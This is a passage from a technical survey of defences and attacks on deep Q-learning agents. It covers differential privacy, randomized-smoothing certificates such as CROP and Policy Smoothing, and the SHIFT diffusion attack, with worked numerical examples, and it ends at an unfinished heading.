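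*Differentially Private Deep Q-Learning for Pattern Privacy Preservation in MEC Offloading* (2023) uses the same kind of functional noise in a network that decides when a device should send computing tasks to a nearby server.

### Private gradient descent

The more common way to train a neural network privately is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which adds noise to the network's updates. In a DQN, each update works like this:

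1. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each transition in the batch.
2. Shorten any gradient whose L2 length exceeds a limit C, so that its length is C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
3. Add up the gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

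Clipping stops any transition from adding more than C to the sum, so the designer knows how much noise is enough to hide that transition's contribution. Every update uses some of the privacy budget.

This works well if neighbouring datasets differ in one record, but badly for Wang and Hegde's purpose, because changing the reward function changes every transition in the batch. The noise therefore has to be B times larger, where B is the batch size (64 in their experiment).

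*Preserving Expert-Level Privacy in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses DP-SGD in a DQN-style method that learns from recorded expert demonstrations, and hides each expert's contribution. It sets ε_p to 10 on three small control tasks and a simulated HIV treatment. The formal guarantee at that level is weak, since exp(10) is about 22,000. A thesis, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Privacy Preserving with Differential Privacy* (2023), adds the same kind of gradient noise to two common DQN variants, Double and Dueling DQN.

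*Differentially Private Temporal Difference Learning with Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Optimization* (2022) also tested private value learning on Pong and two simple control tasks, using a small network of 50 hidden neurons. *Improved Rates of Differentially Private Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2025) used the same three tasks and compared methods by their training loss, which doesn't measure how well an agent plays. Stronger privacy usually slows learning. In the small experiments of *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026), agents with ε_p = 8 levelled off much earlier than agents with ε_p = 5, and non-private agents were faster than both.

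### Why private training does not stop an observation attack

The privacy guarantee limits how much two agents that learned from different data can differ. An observation attack changes the input to a single agent with fixed weights, and the guarantee doesn't limit how much that agent's actions can change as a result.

Suppose an action's Q-value is a linear function of the 7,056 pixels in an Atari frame, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 1/255 brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens the others. This raises the Q-value by 7,056 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.28. If the agent's preferred action leads this one by less than that, and the attack doesn't raise the preferred action's value too, the agent changes its action.

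How privately the agent learned those weights does not affect how far an attacker can move its Q-value. If the same weights had come from coin flips, without any training data, the agent would be perfectly private (ε_p = 0) because its weights would reveal nothing about anyone, but the attacker could still move its Q-value by 0.28. Conversely, the second SA-DQN agent in Pong had every action certified at 1/255 without any privacy guarantee.

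Wang and Hegde's noise could help an attacker. Their analysis of query times assumes that the released value function still contains the noise. With the settings that produce their noise level for ε_p = 0.9, β is about 2,200, so the noise at two positions 0.001 apart has a correlation of about 0.11. The typical difference between the two noise values is 0.43, nearly as large as the highest reward for a single step. An attacker who could query the function might look for a nearby position where the noise favours the wrong action.

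Some researchers credit differential privacy with improving "security". Zhu and colleagues use the word to mean limiting the influence of malicious participants, such as an agent that gives the others false information. Limiting each record's influence can also help against an attacker who poisons a few training records. Neither benefit applies when an attacker alters what a trained agent observes.

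### Mixed evidence from image classifiers

Private training could still make networks more or less robust as a side effect. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and early results suggested that private training made them less robust. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) compared the same network trained on handwritten digits with and without DP-SGD. Without an attack, the ordinary network was right 99.1% of the time and the private one 96.5%. Under a 40-step PGD attack with an L∞ budget of 0.1, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 80.4% and the private network's to 60.9%, so the gap grew from under 3 points to almost 20. More training noise widened it further. The private network also did badly on some changes that no attacker had optimised, such as altered brightness, where its accuracy was 27.6%, compared with 96.7% for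 the ordinary network.

In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) also found private networks less robust to a broad range of attacks. They warn that poorly chosen privacy settings can mask the gradients and make a network look more robust than it is.

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that earlier studies used the wrong settings. The clipping limit and the learning rate have no effect on the privacy guarantee, so a designer can tune them freely. They started from a network pre-trained on public photographs and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy figures under a 20-step PGD attack were:

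| Last layer | Settings | No attack | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, ε_p = 2 | Tuned for accuracy | 92.9% | 0.2% |
| Private, ε_p = 2 | Tuned for robustness | 89.7% | 68.9% |
| Private, ε_p = 2 | Trained on attacked images | 90.5% | 75.6% |
| Not private | Tuned for accuracy | 94.6% | 16.0% |
| Not private | Tuned for robustness | 94.3% | 53.6% |
| Not private | Trained on attacked images | 93.4% | 83.1% |

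The private networks in the first two rows have the same privacy guarantee, but under attack one is almost always wrong and the other is right more than two thirds of the time. We can therefore infer almost nothing about robustness from ε_p. With settings tuned for robustness, the private network beats the non-private one by 15 points, but it falls behind again when both train on attacked images.

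The benefit also seems to come from clipping more than from privacy. Bu and Zhang found that networks trained with clipping but no noise, which have no privacy guarantee, could be at least as robust as ordinary ones. Their theory likewise concerns a linear classifier, where clipping stops the harder class from dominating the updates. When they trained whole networks on photographs of faces, an attack of 2/255 cut nearly all of them to about 2% accuracy or less, with or without privacy, though they had not tuned these networks carefully for robustness.

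More recent work mostly supports the pessimistic view. The review *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) concludes that private networks tend to be less robust, and that making networks more robust also tends to weaken privacy. It cites a test of six defences against altered inputs, in which every defence made it easier to tell whether a particular record was in the training data.

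Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, offer the explanation that noise from DP-SGD accumulates in the weights over many updates, and larger weights let a small change to the input shift the output further. In the linear example, random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each weight would by themselves let the attacker shift the output by about 0.22. However, Xu and Chen's theorem gives an upper limit on the loss under attack, and a higher limit doesn't prove a higher loss. They also show that public pre-training, which Bu and Zhang's best results depend on, helps less when the private data look different from the public data. Rotating the private images by 67.5 degrees reduced one network's accuracy from 91% to 37%, even without an attack. Pre-training on photographs may therefore help less with Atari frames, which differ from photographs in far more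 than orientation.

It is not known whether private training makes a Q-network easier or harder to fool. Wang and Hegde did not attack their agent's observations, and there appears to be no published test of such an attack on a privately trained Q-network. A simple experiment would be to train DQNs on Pong with and without DP-SGD until they score equally well, then attack both with PGD. The classifier results suggest that the answer would depend on the clipping limit and learning rate at least as much as on ε_p.

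### Treating the observation as the protected data

Yang-Zhao and Ng apply privacy earlier, before the agent sees any data. Their agent manages an epidemic by deciding whom to quarantine. At each step it receives the shares of N sampled people who are susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered. Changing one person's status lowers one share by 1/N and raises another by the same amount. Adding noise to these shares hides each person's status from the agent, and the theory predicts that the resulting loss in performance shrinks quickly as the population grows.

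The arrangement is meant to protect privacy, but it also limits one kind of observation attack. If an attacker falsifies one person's status at one step, the probability of any action at that step can change by at most a factor of exp(ε_p), plus δ. This is because the action depends only on the noisy shares, so their privacy guarantee also applies to it.

The same reasoning could apply to images if "neighbouring" meant two frames within an attacker's budget of each other. *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* (2019) formalises the similarity between the two definitions. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) used that similarity to build PixelDP, a certified defence for classifiers, but described it as "completely different and orthogonal" to protecting the training set. Phan, Thai and colleagues (2019), in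 *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, added noise to the inputs as well to get both kinds of protection. For a Q-network, this noise would be present in every frame, attacked or not, so the defence would depend on how much noise the agent can tolerate and still play well.

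## Smoothed Q-networks, certificates from added Gaussian noise

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to a network's input and averages the output over many draws of that noise. If an attacker shifts the input by much less than the noise does, the network still receives nearly the same mix of noisy inputs, so its average output can't change much. The proof works for networks of any size because, unlike interval bounds, it doesn't track the change through each layer. CROP and Policy Smoothing apply randomized smoothing to Q-learning. Both give guarantees against L2 attacks, and the strength of those guarantees depends on how much noise the agent can tolerate and still play well.

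### PixelDP's robustness condition

PixelDP, the classifier defence from *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treats an image as a database and its pixels as records. It adds enough noise to make its scores (ε_p, δ)-differentially private for any two images within the attack budget ε of each other.

Let A_k(x) be the noisy score for label k on image x, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any image x′ within the budget and any threshold t, privacy gives

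P(A_k(x) > t) ≤ exp(ε_p) · P(A_k(x′) > t) + δ

The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 is the area under P(A > t) as t runs from 0 to 1. Adding up the inequality over all thresholds therefore gives the same limit for the averages:

E[A_k(x)] ≤ exp(ε_p) · E[A_k(x′)] + δ

Now let k be the label with the highest average score. An attack can lower that average to (E[A_k(x)] − δ)/exp(ε_p) at worst, and can raise a rival's to exp(ε_p) · E[A_i(x)] + δ at most. Label k stays on top if its lowest possible average exceeds every rival's highest, which rearranges to PixelDP's robustness condition:

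E[A_k(x)] > exp(2ε_p) · max_{i≠k} E[A_i(x)] + (1 + exp(ε_p)) · δ

Gaussian noise added directly to the pixels needs a standard deviation of σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · ε/ε_p, where ε is the L2 budget and ε_p is at most 1. The designer can choose ε_p and δ to certify the largest possible attack. If σ is 0.25, the top label averages 0.8 and the runner-up averages 0.2, the best choice is close to δ = 0.05 and ε_p = 0.6, which certifies the top label against L2 attacks of up to 0.059.

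Because later calculations can't weaken a privacy guarantee, the noise can also be added deeper in the network, as long as the designer can limit how much the earlier layers amplify a change to the input. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, the researchers added the noise inside a small separate network that reproduces its input, and connected that network to an existing classifier. The system classified 60% of test images correctly with a certificate against L2 attacks of up to 0.1, but lost 8.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. A network trained without the noise had almost no certified accuracy.

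### A tighter radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, got a much larger guarantee from the same noise by leaving privacy out of the proof. Suppose a network gives label k to a share p of the noisy copies of an image, and an attack of length d moves the centre of the noise. Many different networks would give the same p. The one that loses the most has a flat boundary between its labels, at right angles to the attack. On that network, the share for label k drops to

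Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, so Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84. Put another way, an attack of length d can lower σΦ⁻¹(p) by at most d. It can raise the same quantity for a rival label by at most d as well. The top label therefore stays on top against any attack shorter than

R = σ/2 · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where p_A is the share for the top label and p_B the share for the runner-up. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the radius is 0.21, more than three times what PixelDP's condition gives.

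Cohen and colleagues also proved that this is the largest radius that p_A and p_B alone can guarantee, because for any longer attack, some network with the same two shares changes its answer. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, rates this worst-case approach above certificates derived from differential privacy.

More noise allows a larger certified radius but makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used σ = 0.25 to certify correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, and the classifier's ordinary accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3.0 they needed σ = 1, and certified accuracy fell to 12% and ordinary accuracy to 44%.

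### CROP's certified radius for an action

CROP (Certifying Robust Policies) carries this result over to Q-values. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, define a smoothed Q-function

Q̃(s, a) = E[Q(s + z, a)], with z drawn from N(0, σ²I)

and let the agent take the action with the highest Q̃. In practice the agent makes 10,000 noisy copies of each frame and averages the Q-values over them.

Q-values can have any size, so Wu and colleagues rescale them. If V_min and V_max are the ends of the network's output range, the rescaled value is q(s, a) = (Q̃(s, a) − V_min)/(V_max − V_min). They estimate the range from sample games and clip any output outside it. A poor estimate can shrink the certificate, but the clipping keeps it valid. If a₁ is the best action and a₂ the runner-up, the certified radius is

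r = σ/2 · [Φ⁻¹(q(s, a₁)) − Φ⁻¹(q(s, a₂))]

The formula is sound, because the limit on how much an attack can change σΦ⁻¹ also holds for the average of any output between 0 and 1. An attack of length d can lower σΦ⁻¹(q) by at most d for a₁ and raise it by at most d for a₂, so a₁ keeps the higher value as long as d is less than half the gap between them.

The radius can be tiny, though. If σ = 0.1 and the rescaled values are 0.55 and 0.50, then Φ⁻¹(0.55) is 0.126 and Φ⁻¹(0.50) is 0, so r = 0.05 × 0.126 ≈ 0.006. An attack that changes every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame by one brightness level (1/255) has an L2 length of 84/255 ≈ 0.33, which is 52 times the radius.

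Sampling error reduces the radius further. With 10,000 noisy copies, CROP must allow for an error of 0.012 in each rescaled average at its 95% confidence level. In this example, that cuts the radius to about 0.003. If the rescaled values are less than about 0.024 apart, CROP can't certify the action, and the agent takes it without a certificate.

### Freeway tolerates the noise and Pong does not

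A larger σ would increase the radius if the gap between the Q-values stayed the same, but more noise usually narrows the gap. Wu and colleagues tested this trade-off on agents trained by other researchers, including SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN.

In Freeway, an ordinary DQN tolerated little noise, and its best σ was about 0.1. RADIAL-DQN did best at σ = 1, with a certified radius of 1.6. Both versions of SA-DQN had certified radii above 2.0 at σ = 4, which is four times the whole range of brightness, and still scored as well as before without an attack. On an 84 × 84 frame, a radius of 1.6 covers a change of almost five brightness levels in every pixel. It also covers erasing a 3 × 3 object that differs from its background by 0.5, a change with an L2 length of 1.5 that an L∞ budget of 15/255 would exclude. But the full-frame attack at 15/255, the largest Sun and Zheng used against DP-DQN, has an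 L2 length of 4.94, far outside both radii.

A large radius in Freeway may also make the agent look better than it is, since an agent that ignores the screen and always walks forward has an infinite radius. Agents that keep their scores under such heavy noise may rely little on the picture.

In Pong, nearly all the agents needed a σ between 0.01 and 0.03. Even for a perfect agent, with rescaled values of 1 for its best action and 0 for the others, the certificate at σ = 0.03 would have to use 0.988 and 0.012 to allow for sampling error. The certified radius would then be 0.067, about a fifth of the length of the full-frame 1/255 attack. So CROP could not certify any Pong action against that attack with these settings, although Zhang and colleagues certified all of SA-DQN's actions with their convex relaxation. The relaxation works directly on the L∞ ball, while smoothing has to cover every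 L2 attack of the same length, and most of those change some pixels by far more than 1/255.

The radius in Pong also changes during play. It is small while the ball flies towards the opponent, grows as the ball comes back, and drops sharply once the opponent has missed. Many of the actions with weak certificates therefore hardly matter, which a certificate for the score could take into account but a count of certified actions can't.

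Smoothing is also slow. The agent needs 10,000 passes through the network for every frame, which took between 2 and 9 seconds on the graphics cards that Wu and colleagues used. DP-DQN-O, the slower version of Sun and Zheng's defence, took about 0.15 seconds.

### CROP's lower bounds on the return

CROP has three ways to bound the score over the first H steps of a game. In two of them, the agent adds a single draw of noise to each frame and acts on the noisy frame, without averaging over several draws. Wu and colleagues play 10,000 games of 500 steps this way, with no attacker, and use the scores to calculate how far an attack could lower them.

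The expectation bound starts from the average score and subtracts

(J_max − J_min)/σ · √(2/π) · ε√H

where J_min and J_max are the lowest and highest possible scores. The factor √H is there because an attack of length ε on each of H frames has a combined length of ε√H. With 500 steps, the subtraction is as large as the entire range of scores once ε reaches σ/18. Wu and colleagues themselves consider this bound too loose to be useful.

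The percentile bound is tighter. To bound the median score under attack, it takes a lower percentile of the scores without one:

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.5) − ε√H/σ)

For ε = σ/10 and H = 500, p′ is 1.3%. If only 1.3% of unattacked games end below some score, at least half of attacked games will reach it. At about ε = 0.15σ, p′ is too small to estimate from 10,000 games, so the bound gives no information about larger attacks.

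For the absolute bound, the agent again averages its Q-values. Replacing a₂ in the radius formula with the third-best action gives the radius below which an attack can cause only the best or second-best action, and so on for lower-ranked actions. A search starts from one initial state and follows every action that an attack of size ε could cause at each step. The lowest score in the resulting tree of possible games is the bound. The search then raises ε to the next value at which a new action becomes possible, and extends the tree. RADIAL's greedy worst-case reward follows only one path through such a tree.

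The search needs a deterministic environment that can return to an earlier state, and its tree can grow exponentially. Wu and colleagues limited the search to 200 steps in the Atari games and 10 in CartPole and highway driving. They also counted a lost ball as 0 instead of a negative score, which let the search abandon any branch that had already reached the lowest score found. Some runs still took four to five days.

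In Freeway with ε = 1.2, they certified a score of 2 for RADIAL-DQN at σ = 0.75 and a score of 1 at σ = 1. For SA-DQN trained with the relaxation, the certified score was 3 at ε = 0.001 and σ = 0.005. In Pong, the certified score was above zero only for small σ and a narrow range of small attacks. High bounds were often exact, since a PGD attack brought the score down to the certified value.

The stated confidence is a weak point. Each state's certificate holds with a probability of 95%, so all N hold with a probability of 0.95^N, which falls below a half at 14 states and is almost zero at 200. Wu and colleagues reply that N is usually small because real attackers can alter only a few frames, but their own threat model lets the attacker alter every frame. An easy fix is to require 99.975% confidence for each certificate, which would restore about 95% over 200 states and increase the allowance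 for sampling error only from 0.012 to 0.020.

### An attacker who reacts to the agent's noise

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof for the two bounds from sampled games does not cover an attacker who adapts during the episode. It assumes that the perturbations don't depend on the noise, but a real attacker can watch how the agent responds to one frame and use that to choose how to perturb the next.

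*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a two-frame game. Each frame is reduced to a single number, and each game is plotted as a point whose coordinates are the noisy values of the two frames. Without an attack, the points from many games form a round cloud. An attack fixed in advance moves the whole cloud without changing its shape. The ordinary proof compares these two clouds, and its worst case is a straight line between them.

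But the agent's first action may reveal whether the noise in frame 1 was positive or negative. If the attacker then raises frame 2 after positive noise and lowers it after negative noise, the right half of the cloud moves up and the left half moves down. This changes the cloud's shape instead of only shifting it, so the ordinary proof doesn't apply.

The ordinary proof rests on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 that identifies the worst case when we compare two probability distributions. Kumar and colleagues proved a version for attackers who adapt:

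1. An attacker who makes random choices does no better than one who follows a fixed rule for reacting to what has happened so far. Some outcome of the random choices must be at least as harmful as the average, and the attacker could simply use that one.
2. In the worst case, the attacker spends the whole budget, since moving the cloud further can only help.
3. Consider the last two perturbed frames. With everything before them settled, the noise still to come is an ordinary round cloud, and the worst-case damage depends only on the combined length of the two perturbations. The proof can therefore replace them with one perturbation of the same combined length, on the earlier of the two frames.
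4. Repeating this step back to the start leaves a single perturbation on frame 1. The attacker chooses it before seeing any noise, so the ordinary proof applies again.

The guarantee that follows covers any yes-or-no outcome, such as winning a round. If the agent achieves it with probability p when nobody attacks, then under any attack with a total budget of B,

P(success) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

In Policy Smoothing, the defence that goes with this theorem, the agent adds one draw of Gaussian noise to each new frame and then plays as usual, so it runs about as fast as an undefended agent. For games with many possible scores, Kumar and colleagues bound the probability of reaching each score and combine these bounds into a bound on the average score.

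The agent is the same as the one in CROP's sampled games. An attack of length ε on each of H frames has total length ε√H, and substituting B = ε√H into the theorem gives CROP's percentile formula. The theorem therefore extends that bound to attackers who adapt during the game, whom CROP's proof did not cover.

### Step budgets and episode budgets

CROP gives the attacker a new budget ε for every frame. Policy Smoothing limits the whole episode instead:

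√(‖d₁‖² + ‖d₂‖² + …) ≤ B

where d_t is the change to the frame at step t. The attacker can spread B over the game or save it for a few important moments, such as when the ball approaches the paddle.

Suppose an agent wins 95% of its rounds with noise of σ = 0.2. Since Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, the guaranteed win rate drops to 50% at an attack budget of B = 1.645 × 0.2 ≈ 0.33. Changing every pixel of one frame by 1/255 uses all of that budget. Spread evenly over 100 frames, the same budget allows a change of a tenth of a brightness level per pixel. Changing every pixel of all 100 frames by 1/255 would take a B of about 3.3. To guarantee a 50% win rate against that attack, the agent would need to win 95% of its unattacked rounds with noise of σ = 2.

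Certifying each action separately against an episode budget of B would be wasteful, because the attacker could use the whole budget on any one frame, so every action would need a radius of B. Policy Smoothing instead lets some actions change as long as the overall result is safe.

| Certificate | Agent's noise | What it guarantees | Attack budget | Attacker can adapt during the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
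| CROP, certified radius | Averaged over 10,000 draws | The action at one step | ε per frame | Yes |
| CROP, absolute bound | Averaged over 10,000 draws | The lowest score from one starting state | ε per frame | Yes |
| CROP, percentile bound | One draw | A percentile of the score | ε per frame | Only with Policy Smoothing's theorem |
| Policy Smoothing | One draw | The chance of a result, or the average score | B per episode | Yes |

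Kumar and colleagues tested Policy Smoothing with DQNs on Pong, Freeway and CartPole, and with another algorithm on a continuous-action task. Their version of Pong ends after one point, which usually takes about 100 steps. They trained the agents with noise and calculated each certificate from 10,000 games. The attacker alters each frame once, when it first appears, and the altered version stays in the agent's memory of recent frames.

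Kumar and colleagues attacked agents using a limited total budget, changing a frame only if the resulting action would lose enough Q-value to justify using some of that budget. In Pong and CartPole, the undefended agents did worse under this attack than the smoothed agents are guaranteed to do under any attack. The smoothed agents did much better than their guarantees. Kumar and colleagues say they can't tell whether this is because the guarantees are loose or because their attack was weak. Smoothed agents are hard to attack, so a good score against one attack doesn't show much about how robust they are.

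They proved that the theorem's bound can't be improved without assumptions about the game. Their proof uses a one-step game in which the agent chooses its action by comparing a single pixel with a threshold. Real games are rarely this fragile, but the bound doesn't take that into account.

This probably also explains why the certificates did not scale to full games of Pong. An attacker who wants to win all 21 points would normally have to interfere many times. But the theorem also has to hold for a game in which one changed frame decides the result, so the bound doesn't improve when the attacker would need to interfere more often.

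### S-DQN and later certified methods

Adding noise to an existing agent's observations often makes it play badly. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) smoothed agents already trained with robust methods, including SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN and WocaR-DQN, and compared them with new agents designed for smoothing. Among agents trained with PPO, the older smoothed agents earned less reward without an attack and improved only marginally under attack. The paper concludes that adding smoothing at test time does not make these agents robust.

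This agrees with earlier results. PixelDP had almost no certified accuracy when trained without noise, Kumar and colleagues trained their agents with noise from the start, and an ordinary DQN in Freeway performed poorly at the noise levels CROP needed for a large radius. The new PPO agents are called S-PPO, and some versions combine smoothing with adversarial training.

*Breaking the Barrier* reports higher guaranteed rewards for S-DQN, the corresponding DQN agent, than for earlier smoothed agents. Even without a robust base agent, S-DQN was also more robust than RADIAL-DQN in tests with L∞ PGD and PA-AD attacks. The guaranteed rewards are stronger evidence than these tests, because a smoothed agent, like a diffusion purifier, can look robust simply because its noise makes the gradient unreliable.

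*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains the agent to maximise its certified radius. Training with noise alone teaches an agent to choose good actions from noisy frames, but the radius also depends on the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions. In the example with rescaled values of 0.55 and 0.50, changing them to 0.65 and 0.40 would increase the radius from 0.006 to 0.032 without any extra noise. The larger radius is still only a tenth of the length of the full-frame 1/255 attack.

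*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, published in September 2026, deals with agents whose objective gives extra weight to bad outcomes. A guaranteed average is not enough for such an agent, because a few games can still be disastrous. CROP's percentile bound already offers some protection against this. Using the 10th percentile instead of the median gives a score that the agent will reach in at least 90% of attacked games, but the bound can only cover a smaller attack budget.

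### Noise without a certificate

Adding Gaussian noise to the frames only during training can also make an agent more robust, but it gives no certificate. Wu and colleagues trained a DQN this way with σ = 0.005, the value that had given the best scores under attack. When they smoothed the agent in Freeway, its certified radius was low, and raising σ barely increased it.

Another method puts the noise in the network's weights. NoisyNet, developed to help agents explore, draws the weights of a DQN at random around learned values, so the agent responds slightly differently to the same frame from one draw to the next. In 2017 and 2018, Behzadan and Munir studied whether this parameter-space noise also protects a DQN from attacks. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of their findings, the noisy agents withstood attacks better during training and afterwards, and recovered from them with less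 new experience. Attacks computed on one network also transferred less well to another.

Poor transfer of attacks helps against an attacker who has to develop the attack on a copy of the agent. It helps less against one who knows the distribution of the weights, because that attacker can average the gradient over many draws of the weights and look for a change to the observation that works on most of them.

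The proofs for smoothing also do not carry over to noisy weights. PixelDP allows noise inside a network only if the designer limits how much the earlier layers can amplify a change to the input, and training with noisy weights sets no such limit. If the learned weights are large, a small change to the frame can shift the Q-values by more than the noise does, and the agent will take the wrong action on almost every draw of the noise.

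## SHIFT, realistic false images that defeat DP-DQN

Robust training, purification and smoothing all treat the false frame as the true frame plus a limited change. In 2025, Sun and Zheng, who had built DP-DQN, and two co-authors presented an attack without this limit at the NeurIPS conference. The attack, SHIFT (short for "Stealthy History-Aligned Diffusion Attack"), uses a diffusion model to generate a new frame that looks like ordinary play but shows a different situation. When SHIFT attacks every step in Pong, DP-DQN scores −20.6, nearly as low as an agent with no defence.

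In the paper's main example, a car approaches a crosswalk with a pedestrian ahead, and the safe action is to brake. One version of the attack, SHIFT-O, removes the pedestrian from the camera image and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The other, SHIFT-I, shows an imaginary sequence in which the car has already crossed. In both cases the car keeps going and hits the pedestrian.

### Definitions that replace the norm

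In place of a norm ball, Sun and colleagues restrict the attacker by reference to the valid frames, those that some policy could reach in the real game. A frame s is realistic if it lies close to any valid frame:

‖Proj(s) − s‖₂ ≤ δ₁

Proj(s) is the valid frame nearest to s in L2 distance, and δ₁ is a threshold. This definition does not depend on the true frame, so a realistic frame can show anything that could happen in the game.

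A false frame is semantics-changing if its nearest valid frame differs from the true one. Suppose the ball in Pong covers 2 × 2 pixels and differs from its background by 0.5 in brightness. Moving it elsewhere changes eight pixels, four at the old position and four at the new one. The L2 length of the change is √(8 × 0.5²) ≈ 1.41. If the ball could really have been there, the new frame is also valid, so it is both realistic and semantics-changing.

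Changing every pixel by 15/255 has an L2 length of 4.94, more than three times that of moving the ball. But this noise can't bring the frame closer to the one with the moved ball than to the true one. That would require moving the eight pixels, on average, more than halfway to their new values, a change of 0.25, and the budget is only 0.059 per pixel. The same holds for any two valid frames that differ by more than 2ε in every pixel where they differ. In L∞, the moved ball is the larger change, at 0.5 compared with 0.059 for the noise.

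The definition is purely geometric, so it also counts moving the ball by one pixel or altering a digit of the score. Either change produces a different valid frame, even if the best action stays the same.

Two more definitions deal with time. A false frame s̃_t is history-aligned if its nearest valid frame could have come next, given the last k frames that the agent observed:

Pr(S_t ∈ D(s̃_t) | o_{t−k}, …, o_{t−1}) > 0

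S_t is the state at time t, and D(s̃_t) contains the valid frame nearest to s̃_t, or several if there is a tie. Any event with a probability above zero counts as aligned, even if it is one in a million. Illusory attacks must meet a stricter condition, since their whole sequence must be as probable as normal play.

The observations are trajectory-faithful if they stay close to what really happened:

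Σ_{i=t−k}^{t−1} ‖o_i − s_i‖₂ ≤ δ₂

The imaginary film of the car beyond the crosswalk can align perfectly with its own earlier frames and still be far from faithful. The experiments use substitute measures for all of these properties because nobody can list the valid frames of a complex game.

### The parts of the attack

SHIFT's main component is a diffusion model that predicts the next frame from the last four frames and actions. Sun and colleagues train it on clean games played by a reference agent, so the same model can be used against different victims, but each game needs its own model. On its own, the model produces a frame close to the true next one, which does no harm.

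SHIFT's second component repeatedly adjusts the unfinished frame during the reverse process to lower Q(s, π(s̃)), the value in the true state s of the action the agent will choose when it sees the false frame s̃. PGD has the same objective but can only add noise within its budget. In one Freeway example, these adjustments produce an extra car, which makes the chicken wait unnecessarily.

A theorem in the paper gives a formula for combining this steering with the history-conditioned model, but it doesn't guarantee any amount of damage. Its derivation treats the Q-value as a probability and takes its logarithm, which is undefined when the value is negative, as it is in Pong when the predicted outcome is a loss. The published algorithm omits the logarithm.

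Steering can make a frame look odd, so the last component is a realism check. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a frame and rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained only on clean frames, so it rebuilds unusual ones badly. SHIFT adjusts each frame to reduce the rebuilding error. Stronger steering changes more of the agent's actions but makes the frames less realistic. Sun and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each environment, and in three of the six they also varied it by defence. This tuning is reasonable in a worst-case test because a real attacker could do it too.

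SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I use the same trained networks and differ only in the history the diffusion model receives. SHIFT-O gives it the true frames. SHIFT-I gives it the frames the agent saw, and leaves out the agent's last action so that the model can generate the result of a different one.

Both versions can attack only a fraction of the steps, the ones where the gap between the best and worst Q-values is largest. At the other steps, SHIFT-O passes on the true frame. SHIFT-I can't, because switching back to true frames would reveal that the imagined ones were false, so it keeps generating imagined frames without steering them. An agent facing SHIFT-I therefore hardly sees the real game once the imagined frames begin, even if the attack nominally covers a quarter of the steps.

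### Why purification leaves the false frame in place

A diffusion purifier moves each observation towards ordinary frames. This tends to undo a noise attack, because the nearest ordinary frame is usually the true one. But a frame with the ball in the wrong place already looks ordinary, so DP-DQN's four purified frames will probably all show the ball there. The maximin rule then picks the safest action for that false position.

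Heavier purification is unlikely to help. Adding enough noise would eventually erase the false ball, but the purifier would then have to generate a made-up position for the ball.

Sun and colleagues compared SHIFT with norm-bounded attacks on DP-DQN in Freeway, averaging ten runs per attack:

| Attack | Score | Actions changed | Rebuilding error | Frame-to-frame movement (×10⁻³) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
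| PGD, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 3.45 | 0.81 | 0.9972 | 0.0018 |
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 4.36 | 1.63 | 0.7461 | 0.1669 |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% | 6.06 | 1.34 | 0.5891 | 0.2368 |
| SHIFT-O, every step | 21.8 | 22.8% | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.9990 | 0.0008 |
| SHIFT-I, every step | 10.6 | 51.4% | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.9904 | 0.0175 |

SSIM and LPIPS compare the false frame with the true one. For identical images, SSIM (structural similarity) is 1 and LPIPS, which compares features extracted by a neural network, is 0. The movement column gives the Wasserstein-1 distance between consecutive false frames, which measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one into the next.

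Under SHIFT-O, DP-DQN scores 21.8, about what an agent gets by always walking forward, so the attack removes the whole benefit of watching the traffic. SHIFT-I halves the score again. By both similarity measures, SSIM and LPIPS, SHIFT-O's frames are closer to the true frames than those of PGD at 1/255, which barely affects the agent. But both measures average over the whole picture, and a missing car occupies very little of it, so a frame can score 0.9990 even when the one object that matters is missing.

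The L2 comparison supports the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues report that frames from their history-conditioned model are closer to the true frames than PGD's, even at small PGD budgets. If those budgets include 1/255, SHIFT's average L2 change is below 0.33, the amount produced by changing a single pixel by a third of the brightness range. Either SHIFT leaves most frames almost unchanged and makes larger changes in a few, or the comparison measures the model's predictions without the steering.

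### Testing the claim to break every defence

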